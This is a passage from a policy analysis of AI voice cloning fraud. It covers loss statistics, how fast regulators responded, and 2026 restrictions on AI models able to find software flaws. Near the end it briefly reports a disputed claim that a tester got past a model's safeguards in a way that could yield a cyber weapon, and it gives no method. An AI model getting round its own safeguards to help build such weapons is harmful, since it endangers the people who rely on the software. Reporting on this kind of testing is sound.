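The last row shows the FBI's totals minus the sum of its figures for each type. The FBI does not explain the gap, which accounts for two fifths of the complaints.

Distress scams account for about 0.6% of the losses. That figure may include scams that didn't use a cloned voice, because the FBI's wording could refer to distress scams of every kind. It may also leave out some distress scams, because the FBI gives each complaint only one crime type and might file a fake kidnapping like the one in Martinez under extortion.

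Business email compromise is a scam in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to make a company send a payment. It can involve phone calls and video meetings as well as email. If every AI-related complaint about business email compromise or confidence and romance fraud had involved a cloned voice, the losses would come to $49 million, or 5.5% of the total. The true share is probably lower, because criminals also use chatbots to write the emails and romantic messages.

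Cloned voices also appear in investment scams, where a fake celebrity or executive recommends a worthless scheme. The FBI does not separate these from scams that used only AI-written messages or fake videos. The $893 million therefore covers every kind of AI, and nobody can tell from it how much involved cloned voices.

The count clearly misses some voice cloning fraud. The alleged $129 million scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026. If the group stole at a steady rate, it took about $77 million in 2025, two and a half times the FBI's figure for all AI-related business email compromise that year. Some victims were outside the United States, and others may not have complained, or may not have known that AI was involved when they did.

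### What makes a complaint "AI-related"

A complaint gets the label if the information in it refers to artificial intelligence, even if the FBI has not established that the criminal used any. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, this almost certainly leads to an undercount, because many victims never realise that AI was involved.

The label can also be applied to fraud that involved no AI. A victim may blame AI for a call in which an actor sobbed into the phone, and a fake investment in an "AI trading robot" may be labeled as AI fraud even if the criminals used no AI. The investment cases could matter a good deal because investment fraud makes up 71% of the losses.

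News reports have tended to overlook this. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* described the $632 million in investment losses as "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, though the FBI had confirmed only that the complaints mentioned AI. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) called the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is probably true of AI fraud as a whole, because many victims never complain, but it is a guess, since the FBI did not count unreported cases.

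AI-related complaints account for about 7% of all investment fraud losses. The FBI makes a similar leap when it takes the size of the remainder as proof that many victims do not recognise AI. Some surely don't, but much of the rest may be fraud that didn't involve AI.

### Fraud losses before and after 2024

The FTC has collected comparable figures for longer. Older adults are a useful group to follow because distress scams often target grandparents. The FTC's October 2026 report to Congress gives the losses that people aged 60 and over reported each year, as Rijo (2026), in *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*, sets out:

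| Year | Reported losses | Approximate change | What happened that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.6 billion | | |
| 2021 | $1.0 billion | +67% | |
| 2022 | $1.6 billion | +60% | |
| 2023 | $1.9 billion | +19% | Cheap voice cloning arrived |
| 2024 | $2.4 billion | +26% | The FCC ruling and the FTC's impersonation rule took effect |
| 2025 | $3.0 billion | +25% | |

Losses have not fallen. The table is poor evidence that voice cloning increased them, because they grew fastest in the two years before cheap cloning became available.

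A small number of very large thefts account for most of the money in these totals. Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that 6,769 older people lost $100,000 or more in 2025, up from 1,136 in 2020. They were 6% of those who reported a loss, and they lost 70% of the money. Everyone else lost about $900 million combined. That group includes nearly anyone who paid a few thousand dollars after a distress call, so the number of such calls could double or halve without visibly changing the $3 billion total.

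Novak (2026) points out in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* that the FTC's report has no data on AI scams.

Impostor scams, in which a criminal pretends to be somebody else, are closer to the subject. The FTC recorded losses to these scams of $2.95 billion in 2024 and $3.5 billion in 2025. But the category includes criminals posing as officials, banks and romantic partners, mostly without a cloned voice. Reports of government impostors rose 40% in 2025, which the FTC (2026) attributes partly to fake messages about unpaid road tolls.

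All these figures depend on who complains. The FTC (2025) cites research that found only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. If that share rose to 6%, reported losses could rise by a quarter with no increase in fraud. A higher reporting rate is probably not the main reason for the 2025 increase, since the number of reports from older people grew by only 12% and the largest losses grew much faster. The FTC estimates that older adults actually lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion in 2025.

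Adding the FBI's total to the FTC's would not help either, because the two sets of data overlap, according to *New FBI Report* from AARP, the American organisation for older people. The government has no combined count. Bagdoyan (2026), in *Consumer Protection*, told a congressional committee that at least 13 agencies work against scams without a common definition of one. He was testifying for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It had recommended in April 2025 that the agencies agree on a definition and produce a single estimate, but the FBI disagreed with both recommendations.

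Australia's government says that losses to scams fell 13.1% between 2022 and 2023, and it credits its National Anti-Scam Centre, which shares information among agencies, banks and telephone companies. The fall is encouraging because American losses were rising at the time. But the centre opened only in July 2023, and a single year's drop could have several causes. The fall also came before Australia passed its scam prevention law in 2025, so it isn't evidence that the law works. Britain's trend is disputed, and neither Australia's nor Britain's totals separate cloned voices from other scams.

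### Numbers from vendors, surveys and forecasts

Because official figures are lacking, other figures have filled the gap, many of them from companies that sell protection against AI fraud. Goldstein and Sattar, for example, reported a 20-fold rise in synthetic voice attacks on financial institutions in 2024. That could be an increase from 5 attacks to 100 or from 5,000 to 100,000, so without the underlying counts it is almost no help in estimating losses. Attacks may still have increased, because the tools had become cheaper and better.

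Surveys have a different weakness, because respondents have no reliable way to tell AI voice scams from ordinary phone scams. In the spring of 2023 the antivirus company McAfee surveyed about 7,000 people in seven countries and reported that one in four had experienced an AI voice scam or knew somebody who had. One in ten said it had happened to them, which is the more useful figure because several people can know the same victim. Of those, 77% said they had lost money. If the same were true of the roughly 260 million adults in the United States, about 20 million Americans would have lost money to cloned voices within months of the arrival of cheap tools, which is very hard to believe. Respondents probably counted ordinary phone scams.

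The 2025 survey in which a third of 125 financial executives reported deepfake attacks is more believable, since companies investigate their losses. But even if the executives were a random sample, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points. The share of institutions that have faced at least one deepfake is also a poor measure of how often attacks happen or succeed.

The best-known forecast is from the consulting firm Deloitte, which predicted in 2024 that generative AI could help push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. The forecast seems to cover fraud of every kind, since its starting figure is close to the $12.5 billion that the FBI recorded for all internet crime in 2023, but people often repeat the $40 billion as the future cost of AI fraud. The forecast is plausible for total fraud because the FBI's total had already reached $20.9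 billion by 2025. For AI fraud alone to reach $40 billion, the FBI's figure of $893 million would have to grow 45-fold in two years.

### Did the FCC's ruling reduce fraudulent calls?

The simplest test of the FCC's February 2024 ruling would compare the number of illegal calls with artificial voices before and after it. Nobody appears to have published such a count, and telephone companies do not normally listen to the calls they carry. The FBI's AI label began a year after the ruling, so it provides no earlier figures for comparison.

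A count of blocked calls would be easier to get but a weak substitute. If companies block twice as many calls while criminals place three times as many, more calls get through. Researchers could instead record the calls that arrive at a large set of unused telephone numbers and track how many use artificial speech. This would still miss distress calls targeted at a specific family.

The ruling's effect on fraud is therefore unknown, though it was probably small because the fraud was already a crime.

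### Did warnings help people recognise the scams?

In December 2024 the FBI issued a public announcement about criminals' use of generative AI. In September 2025 the FBI and the American Bankers Association's foundation released an illustrated guide to deepfake scams, and in December 2025 the FBI warned about altered photos and videos in fake kidnappings. FTC staff took part in nearly 500 outreach events in the year covered by its 2025 report, about 140 of them for older people and those who work with them. Neither agency seems to have published a test of whether people who received the advice lost less money.

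If warnings were teaching people to spot scams, the share of people reporting a scam who lost money to it should have fallen. Among people aged 60 and over, it was 26% in both 2024 and 2025. Among people of all ages, it rose from 27% in 2023 to 38% in 2024. Neither share fell, but this is a crude test because people who hang up on a scammer may not file a report. Scams may also have become more convincing, in which case losses would have been worse without the warnings.

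A bank could test the advice better by sending it to a random half of its customers and comparing losses between the two halves. It would need a very large number of customers, because few people lose money to a cloned voice in any year. A cheaper test would be to place harmless calls, with permission obtained well in advance, and record how many people in each half asked a checking question.

Warnings can work when they reach a person during the fraud. In an FBI programme called Operation Level Up, agents identify and contact people who are sending money to fake cryptocurrency investments. PPC Land reports that agents notified 3,780 victims in 2025, of whom 78% did not know they were being cheated. The FBI estimates that this saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each. The estimate depends on how much the victims would otherwise have sent, which nobody can observe, but some did stop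 large payments they were about to make. Investment scams last for weeks or months, which gives agents time to step in, whereas Deborah Del Mastro's ordeal was over in five hours.

### Did the impersonation rule reduce impersonation?

By June 2026 the FTC had brought a dozen cases under its rule against impersonating governments and businesses, and had obtained more than $70 million for consumers. That is about 2% of the $3.6 billion that people reported losing to business and government impersonators in 2024 and 2025. The defendants included sellers of health insurance and debt relief, and none seems to have used a cloned voice.

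Reported losses show no sign that the rule deterred anyone. Older adults' reported losses to government impostors rose 47% in 2024, the year the rule took effect. Separate FBI data show that losses to the same kind of scam among people over 60 nearly doubled in 2025, from $208 million to $413 million.

Losses to business and government impostors, which the rule covers, rose 16%, from $1.66 billion in 2024 to about $1.92 billion in 2025. Losses to other impostors, such as fake romantic partners, rose by about 22%, and losses to all fraud by about 25%. The slower growth is consistent with a modest deterrent effect, but it could have many other causes, because these scams use different methods and reach different victims. The comparison is also imperfect because the rule may cover some of the other impostors, such as fake technical support, and was already in force for most of 2024. The case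 for deterrence would be persuasive only after several years of widening differences.

### Money that the FBI froze

The strongest American evidence of an effect comes from freezing payments. When a victim reports a transfer quickly, an FBI team asks the banks to freeze the money before the thieves move it on. PPC Land reports that in 2025 the team acted on 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58%. Most of the frozen money would presumably have reached the criminals otherwise, so this result does not depend on a trend or a comparison group. The FTC describes an older person who wired $49,500 in December 2024 after a fake Microsoft warning and reported it quickly enough for the FBI to have the whole amount frozen.

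Freezing payments suits executive impersonation well, because company wire transfers are large and easy to trace, and most of the FBI team's past cases involved business email compromise. It does not matter to the bank whether the voice on the phone was real. The average incident in 2025 involved almost $300,000, but the FBI has not said how many of the frozen payments followed a call with a cloned voice.

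## How long did each response take, and why did the times differ?

ElevenLabs restricted its cloning tool nine days after opening it to the public. Federal prosecutors took more than two years to make the $129 million case public, and no large bank appears to have announced that it was dropping voice authentication. Depending on the starting date, the FCC's ruling took 18 days, 13 months or five years. Institutions acted fastest when they could use existing powers and slowest when they had to find criminals abroad or wait for Congress.

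### The intervals

The table shows the time to each response from three starting points: the March 2019 theft from the British energy firm, the launch of ElevenLabs' tool on January 23, 2023, and the event that prompted the response, if there was one.

| Response | Date | Years since the first reported crime | Time since cheap public tools | Time since its own trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs limits free cloning | February 1, 2023 | 3.9 | 9 days | Days after misuse on 4chan |
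| Senator Brown questions six financial companies | May 4, 2023 | 4.1 | 3 months | About 2 months after a reporter fooled Lloyds |
| FCC rules on AI voices | February 8, 2024 | 4.9 | 13 months | 18 days after the Biden robocall |
| FTC's impersonation rule takes effect | April 2024 | 5.0 | 14 months | 3 years after the Supreme Court's *AMG* decision |
| Lingo agrees to pay the first penalty over the Biden robocall | August 2024 | 5.4 | 19 months | 7 months after the robocall |
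| British banks must refund most victims | October 7, 2024 | 5.6 | 20 months | 8 years after the Which? complaint |
| New Hampshire's deepfake crime takes effect | January 1, 2025 | 5.8 | 23 months | No clear trigger |
| FBI publishes its first count of AI-related losses | April 2026 | 7.1 | 38 months | No clear trigger |
| Prosecutors unseal the $129 million case | November 5, 2026 | 7.6 | 45 months | 28 months after the alleged scheme began |
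| A large bank drops voice authentication | None known by December 2026 | More than 7.7 | More than 46 months | More than 45 months after the Lloyds test |

The choice of starting date matters most for the FCC. Its ruling looks very late if regulators should have acted on the 2019 theft, but it is one of the fastest in the table if the count starts from the robocall. The British refund rule is the slowest when counted from its trigger. But those eight years overstate how long people went without protection, because a voluntary code already gave many British victims a chance of a refund in 2019.

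A short interval does not prove that an institution was responding to voice cloning. The FTC's rule took effect 14 months after cheap tools became available, but the agency had started work on it in 2021 for a different reason. The prosecution and the FBI's count came late by every measure in the table.

### Where the time went

A response can involve five stages: someone warns of the harm, an agency clarifies how existing law applies, legislators or regulators make new law, officials enforce the law, and the harm decreases. Some responses skip a stage, as when prosecutors brought the wire fraud case under a 1952 law.

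Warnings came early, but few people acted on them. In September 2019, The Next Web predicted that AI impersonation would become more common if such attacks succeeded. It also reported that the insurer Euler Hermes had covered the energy firm's entire loss. The reimbursement and the lack of a suspect probably reduced pressure for new rules. After cheap tools arrived, warnings followed within weeks. By the end of March 2023, Lisa O'Connor, head of security research at the consulting firm Accenture, was advising companies to treat voice authentication as obsolete, according to IT Brew's *Voice generation AI blows through bank’s voice ID security* (2023). She accepted that a voice could still be one factor among several but wanted companies to phase it out.

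Most of the FCC's response time passed before it started clarifying the law. Of the 381 days between the opening of ElevenLabs' tool and the release of the ruling, 296 passed before the FCC voted to open its inquiry into AI and robocalls. It had already opened a different AI inquiry, about the use of radio spectrum, in August 2023 (Akin Gump, *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Another 67 days passed between the vote on robocalls and the fake Biden call.

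After that the FCC moved quickly. Its chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, announced her proposal on January 31, ten days after the robocall, according to Brownstein's *FCC Declares AI-Generated Calls Subject to TCPA*. The FCC issued the ruling eight days later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024) attributes the proposal both to the robocall and to comments from 26 state attorneys general, which had arrived five days before the call. The FCC could probably have issued the same ruling in the summer of 2023, since the wording of the TCPA had not changed and press reports about the cloning of relatives' voices had appeared that spring.

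The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had a similar opportunity when senators wrote to it in July 2023. Loeb & Loeb's *Regulators Raise Their Voice Over the Risk of AI Voice Cloning* (2023) described regulators in several sectors as worried at the time. The bureau does not appear to have made a rule, whereas the FCC took less than three months to answer the questions it had asked.

New laws and rules took longer because more people have to agree on them. The FTC spent about 27 months on its rule, and the first state criminal laws covering deepfake fraud took effect almost two years after cheap voice cloning tools became available. Congress has not passed a law on voice cloning fraud. The fraud was already illegal, which limited the harm from these delays.

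Enforcement was slower where victims lost money. Nobody lost money in the Biden robocall case, and officials traced the call in about two weeks and secured a penalty within seven months. In the $129 million case, prosecutors made the first arrest about 23 months after the scheme allegedly began, and the companies lost their money in the meantime. The FCC (2024) had promised state attorneys general new tools, but the best-known TCPA award since its ruling went to voters who sued privately.

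Nobody has measured a fall in harm in the United States, so the final stage has no date there. The closest evidence is the disputed drop in British losses after the refund rule, but those losses are not specific to cloned voices. For voice cloning fraud, the longest delays came before institutions began to act and after they had the legal power to do so.

### Intimate deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes are a useful comparison because they depend on similar technology and Congress did pass a law about them. States had been passing laws against publishing intimate images without consent for more than a decade. In 2022 Congress let victims sue over such images in federal court, but the law did not mention images made or altered by computer, so it was unclear whether deepfake victims could use it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025).

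The bill that became the Take It Down Act was introduced on June 18, 2024 (Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes*). My Privacy Blog's *The Take It Down Act*, not a strong source, traces it to a 2023 case in Aledo, Texas, where a student made fake nude pictures of classmates and posted them on Snapchat. The House passed the bill 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025, eleven months after its introduction.

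The criminal part of the Act applied at once. Platforms had another year to set up a process for removing an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026) began enforcing the duty when that year ended, having written to major platforms the week before. It also warned 12 companies offering tools for making fake nude images that they could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation (FTC).

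The first person convicted under the Take It Down Act was James Strahler of Ohio. Local police first charged him in January 2025, and the FBI took over after more women reported harassment that June. WHIO's *Man accused of cyberstalking, creating AI-generated obscene material learns punishment* (2026) reports that he pleaded guilty in April 2026 to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries. In September a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison, according to Cole's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (2026).

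The sentence came 16 months after the Act became law, which is quick for a new federal crime. But the Act allows at most two years for publishing one of these images if it shows an adult and three if it shows a child, so Strahler's other crimes probably account for most of the 15 years, much as the old caller ID law accounted for Kramer's fine.

This case was easier to handle than a distress scam. Strahler lived in the United States, some victims knew him, and he left thousands of images on his phone and online. A platform can also limit further harm by taking down a picture after the victim complains, but the victim of a distress scam has usually lost the money by then. Even so, the Act shows that Congress can pass a law on deepfakes in under a year, so legislative slowness alone doesn't explain why it has passed none on voice cloning fraud. Congress had much less need for one because wire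 fraud law already covered much of that conduct.

### Caller ID spoofing

Caller ID spoofing is older than voice cloning but has a similar early history. Faking a number once required expensive equipment. By the mid-2000s, websites let anyone do it for a small fee, and some also offered to disguise the caller's voice, such as by making a man sound like a woman. Members of Congress described this history in the debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009* (2010). One of their examples was a New York identity theft ring that had stolen more than $15 million from over 6,000 people, often using spoofed calls.

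The FCC had investigated spoofing, but no law banned it, even when the caller meant to cause harm. Representative Tim Murphy introduced a bill in 2006, and the House passed it that December. The House passed similar bills in 2007, by 413 votes to 1, and in 2009, by 418 to 1. The Senate did not pass a spoofing bill until the 2009–2010 Congress, and the President signed the Truth in Caller ID Act on December 22, 2010 (GovInfo's *Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009* (2010)). The FCC issued rules the following year, according to the law firm Severson & Werson. Banning spoofing with harmful intent took more than four years, despite little opposition in the House.

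The ban did not end spoofing. In the 2010 debate, Representative Rick Boucher warned that it "could be of limited value" if spoofing services never checked whether their customers owned the numbers they displayed. When Congress ordered STIR/SHAKEN in 2019, it called for "speedy implementation", as Trusty (2026) recalled in *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* after about five years of deployment. In December 2025, the FCC (2025) said criminals were using the growing number of internet telephone companies to get around these protections. More than 15 years after Boucher's warning, the FCC's May 2026 proposal would require better proof that a customer has the right to a number.

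It is hard to tell whether spoofing has declined. The FCC received 906,622 informal complaints about robocalls and related practices from 2020 to 2024, a significant decrease, according to In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report*. Fewer complaints could mean fewer illegal calls, or that people have stopped answering unknown numbers or given up complaining.

The law on spoofing was slow to pass, but it later made a fast response possible. In 2010 Representative Eliot Engel, one of its sponsors, asked colleagues to imagine someone faking a political opponent's number just before a close election. Steve Kramer did something very similar in 2024, and the FCC had the power to fine him because Congress had passed the law 13 years earlier.

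### Six explanations

Six conditions might explain why some responses were faster: an existing law that fits, a single responsible agency, politically influential victims, an inexpensive remedy, offenders whom authorities can identify and reach, and a visible event. The FCC's ruling had all of these except a known offender, since Kramer's name became public only afterward, so we can't tell from it which condition mattered. Cases that had some conditions and lacked others are more informative.

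The best-supported explanation for the different response times is whether an existing law already applied. The FCC handled both spoofing and AI voices. It could act on AI voices within 18 days of the robocall because it already had the TCPA, but on spoofing it had to wait more than four years for Congress. The $129 million case is a counterexample, since wire fraud law plainly covered it and the investigation still took years. An existing law can remove the legal delay, but it doesn't remove the time needed to investigate.

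Having a single responsible agency also seems to help, as the many federal agencies that work against scams still have no combined count of them. But the FCC alone oversees STIR/SHAKEN, and in 2026, seven years after Congress ordered the system, it was still proposing to close loopholes. That system required the FCC to change the behaviour of thousands of telephone companies, whereas the ruling on AI voices only required its commissioners to agree.

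Victims' political influence could explain why states protected candidates before fraud victims. The spoofing bill is evidence against that explanation, because it stalled in the Senate for years even though members of Congress knew that callers had faked a colleague's office number to prank that member's constituents. Sympathy may matter as much as power, since the students in Aledo had no lobby of their own.

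ElevenLabs' first restriction was easy to introduce because the company only had to ask users to pay. The FCC's ruling was also easy because it didn't require anyone to adopt a new system. The FTC's proposed ban on impersonating individuals would have cost honest companies almost nothing, but it still needed officials who wanted to finish it, and it stalled around the change of president in January 2025.

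Whether officials could reach the offender made a clear difference to enforcement. Kramer and Strahler were in the United States, and officials identified both within months. The men in the $129 million case were abroad, and so was their money. But more effort can partly overcome distance. After President Trump's order of March 2026, American agents and prosecutors helped police in more than ten countries raid scam centres, according to the Justice Department. The FBI said that its operation against these centres had seized nearly $17 billion and warned over 11,000 Americans of scam attempts. Those figures cover scams of every kind and don't show how much of this involved cloned voices.

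The quickest responses followed visible events: the celebrity clones on 4chan, the Biden robocall and probably the Aledo case. Banks are the exception, as many kept their voice checks even after a further demonstration in November 2024, 21 months after the Lloyds test. NCFA's *Can Cloned Voices Crack Bank Security?* (2024) describes how the BBC's Shari Vahl used a clone of her own voice to pass the checks of two major banks.

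American banks normally bear the loss when a thief breaks into an account, so frequent thefts by voice clone would have given them a strong incentive to change. Their inaction could mean that such thefts were rare, that checks the public cannot see were stopping them, or that banks cared more about shorter calls. Records of account break-ins would help settle the question, but the banks have not published theirs.

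## What does this case show about AI capabilities that advance faster?

Voice cloning fraud is a limited guide to how institutions will handle AI capabilities that advance faster. The response showed that existing laws can apply to people who misuse a new tool, but it showed much less about controlling a tool before anyone misuses it, because American agencies never restricted the cloning software itself. With AI-assisted hacking, an AI company and then the US government limited access to powerful models in 2026 because of what hackers might do with them, without waiting for a major attack.

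### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the technology policy researcher David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling new technology. Early on, people can change a technology easily but do not know what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a paper on AI regulation, notes that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable. He favoured controls that can adapt as evidence arrives.

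Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, is closely associated with a related idea called the pacing problem. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), he wrote that technologies were developing ever faster while legal oversight was, if anything, slowing down. He expected outdated rules to govern some problems and no meaningful rules to govern others. Recent papers apply this theory to AI, though they restate it more than they test it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites the observation that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had released it widely, and *The Moral Check* (2026) contrasts exponential progress in AI with slow moral deliberation.

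Voice cloning fits only half of Collingridge's dilemma, the problem that a technology's harms are hard to foresee early on and the technology is hard to change once they are clear. The danger was foreseeable, since Google's researchers had named it in 2018. But changing course later was difficult, because banks had enrolled millions of customers in voice authentication and developers cannot recall cloning models that people have already downloaded.

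Marchant's two predictions hold up somewhat better. Regulation E, which leaves most deceived American bank customers to bear their losses, is a good example of an outdated rule. Companies that sell voice clones have had few specific duties in the United States. But the 1991 law on robocalls is a counterexample, because the FCC's 13-month delay in confirming that the law covered AI voices had little to do with its age.

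A regulator that waits can also see how criminals use a tool, and may avoid a rule that needlessly burdens honest users. California quickly passed a law on election deepfakes, but a judge soon blocked most of it. China's early rules require consent prompts, which a thief can ignore. Britain moved more gradually, and by the time refunds became mandatory in 2024, there was evidence that banks in a voluntary scheme repaid far more than banks outside it.

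Regulators learn from waiting only if someone collects evidence in the meantime. The FBI did not count complaints involving AI separately until 2025, so for two years after voice cloning became cheap, American agencies learned very little about how much money people were losing to it.

### Was voice cloning an easy case or a hard one?

The argument from voice cloning to other AI capabilities goes roughly like this:

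1. Most public institutions took more than a year to respond after cheap cloning tools appeared.
2. Whatever slowed them down will also be present when other AI capabilities spread.
3. Those capabilities will improve faster than voice cloning did.
4. Institutions will therefore fall further behind, and more people will be harmed.

There is good evidence that regulators and institutions responded slowly to voice cloning fraud. It is less clear that other AI capabilities will advance faster than voice cloning did, because voice cloning itself advanced quickly, from easily spotted fakes to parity with human speech in about six years. Most of the disagreement is about whether voice cloning was a typical case.

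Pessimists can call voice cloning fraud an easy case because an old law covered the crime, the harm was familiar, and individual losses were limited. On this view, institutions that struggled with it should do worse with anything harder. Optimists can reply that it was unusually hard because many offenders were abroad, the tools were free or nearly free, and the targets were often ordinary people with no security staff.

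The pessimists are right that existing law already covered the criminals, but that is not unique to voice cloning. Hacking has been a federal crime in the United States since the 1980s, whether or not the hacker uses AI. In both cases, much less law applied to the companies that make the tools. That gap matters most for irreversible harms, such as an epidemic started with AI's help, because punishing the culprit afterwards would do little good.

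Voice cloning fraud was a familiar kind of crime, which helped prosecutors because juries already understand lying for money. That familiarity probably also made the problem seem less urgent, because a distress call with a cloned voice looks like any other scam in the statistics. A stranger harm might get attention sooner, so I would not expect a worse response to faster-advancing capabilities just because their harms are less familiar.

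The pessimists' best point is that each voice cloning fraud caused a limited loss. Deborah Del Mastro lost $5,400, and the largest loss that prosecutors itemised in the $129 million case was $11.6 million. These losses are serious, but institutions can learn from them and protect the next family or company. A response that comes a year late is far less tolerable if the first incident could kill thousands of people.

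Many offenders were abroad, as optimists note, although Steve Kramer, who arranged the fake Biden call, was not. Hackers are often abroad too, which is a reason to expect similar trouble with hacking.

Free tools made voice cloning hard to control, and the same seems likely to happen with other capabilities. The research organisation Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the most advanced models by a year or less. A new capability may therefore be limited for some months to a few companies, which governments can find and regulate, before it becomes about as hard to control as voice cloning. A regulator that needed 13 months, as the FCC did, could miss those months entirely.

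The optimists' best argument is that voice cloning fraud exploits a human weakness that no update can fix. A software project can fix a flaw once and send the repair to everyone, and the same AI that helps attackers find flaws can help the project find them first. But a cloning model doesn't help a mother who answers the phone tell whether the caller is her daughter.

Voice cloning fraud was therefore fairly easy to prosecute, at least in law, but hard to prevent. Whether the response to other capabilities goes better or worse will depend on how much it relies on prevention.

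### What a 13-month delay means when costs fall quickly

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise an Epoch AI study of how much it costs to reach a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell about 47% per quarter, which compounds to roughly 13-fold per year. The fall over a delay of 13 months, or 13/12 of a year, is:

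$$13^{13/12} \approx 16$$

If an AI model needs $16,000 of computing to carry out an attack when a regulator first hears about it, the same attack would cost about $1,000 by the time a regulator as slow as the FCC responded.

The result depends on how fast prices are assumed to fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices for a given level of performance fall 5- to 10-fold per year, or 6- to 12-fold over 13 months. It also finds that running the most advanced models has become more expensive, so criminals who want the newest abilities do not benefit from lower prices immediately. But Roodman and Bye find that prices fall at a rate of 75-fold per year just after a model first reaches a given score, slowing to 4.7-fold per year two years later. The price of a brand-new capability might therefore fall closer to 40-fold over 13 months.

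None of this shows that harm grows 16-fold. The benchmarks do not measure voice cloning or crime, and Roodman and Bye warn that they are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Price was also no longer the obstacle for voice cloning by 2023. If the man who called Del Mastro paid $5 for a month of cloning, a 16-fold price cut would have saved him $4.69 on a $5,400 theft. The harder parts were presumably finding a victim, keeping her on the phone for five hours and moving the money.

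Cheaper AI matters most where cost is what stops people. A lone criminal may be unable to afford a $16,000 attack but able to afford a $1,000 one. Defenders get the same price drop, though, and a bank or software company can usually spend more on AI than a small gang can. The calculation is best read as a measure of how much can change while a regulator deliberates.

### Hacking in 2026: who acted before the harm?

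On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. It gave selected partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in important software. The company said the industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

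InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, quoted commenters who suspected marketing and recalled that OpenAI had once held back GPT-2, a much weaker model. Epoch AI's June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Reports of serious flaws rose afterwards, though Epoch AI thinks some of the increase may come from more people looking for them. In May the OECD's *AI Accelerates Cybersecurity Threats and Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) classed the model as a credible hazard with no harm reported yet.

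Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, on June 9. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Rozenshtein, a law professor, describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

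The order was fast because the department used a letter that imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, with no public comment. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could produce a working cyber weapon. Anthropic disputed this, saying that the tester had found a narrow weakness and a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

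The law was uncertain too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* asks whether a company exports anything when a foreigner gets an answer from its model. The user never receives the model's weights, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on the answers. The essay calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain". It also notes that one rule cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in certain countries, while the order covered every foreign national.

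The department lifted the controls on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Users got the models back the next day with new safeguards, after a 19-day suspension (McCann, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*).

On October 21, fixes came out for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. The flaws, which researchers found while working with AI models, could let a stranger run commands on a web server. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports OpenAI's claim that AI found the problem before attackers did. That may be true, but Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws four days before the fixes came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit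 Sensors*, reports that several other security companies also saw early attempts.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) urged organisations to list their PHP systems and install the fixes immediately (EconoTimes, *AI-Assisted PHP Research Uncovers Flaws as Maintainers Triage Reports*, 2026). By October 26, SC Media UK had reported successful attacks only on a researcher's decoy servers. In November, PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, including one that the October patch had left unresolved (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

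| 2026 | Who acted | What they did | Authority | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic | Limited Mythos Preview to selected partners | Its own product decision | Before any public release |
| June 12 | Commerce Department | Ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users | Export control law, on a disputed reading | Three days after release, following a demonstration |
| October 21 | PHP's developers | Published fixes | Their own software, though each website must install them | After the first attack attempts, before any reported mass attack |
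| October | CISA | Urged organisations to patch | Advice | After PHP published the fixes |

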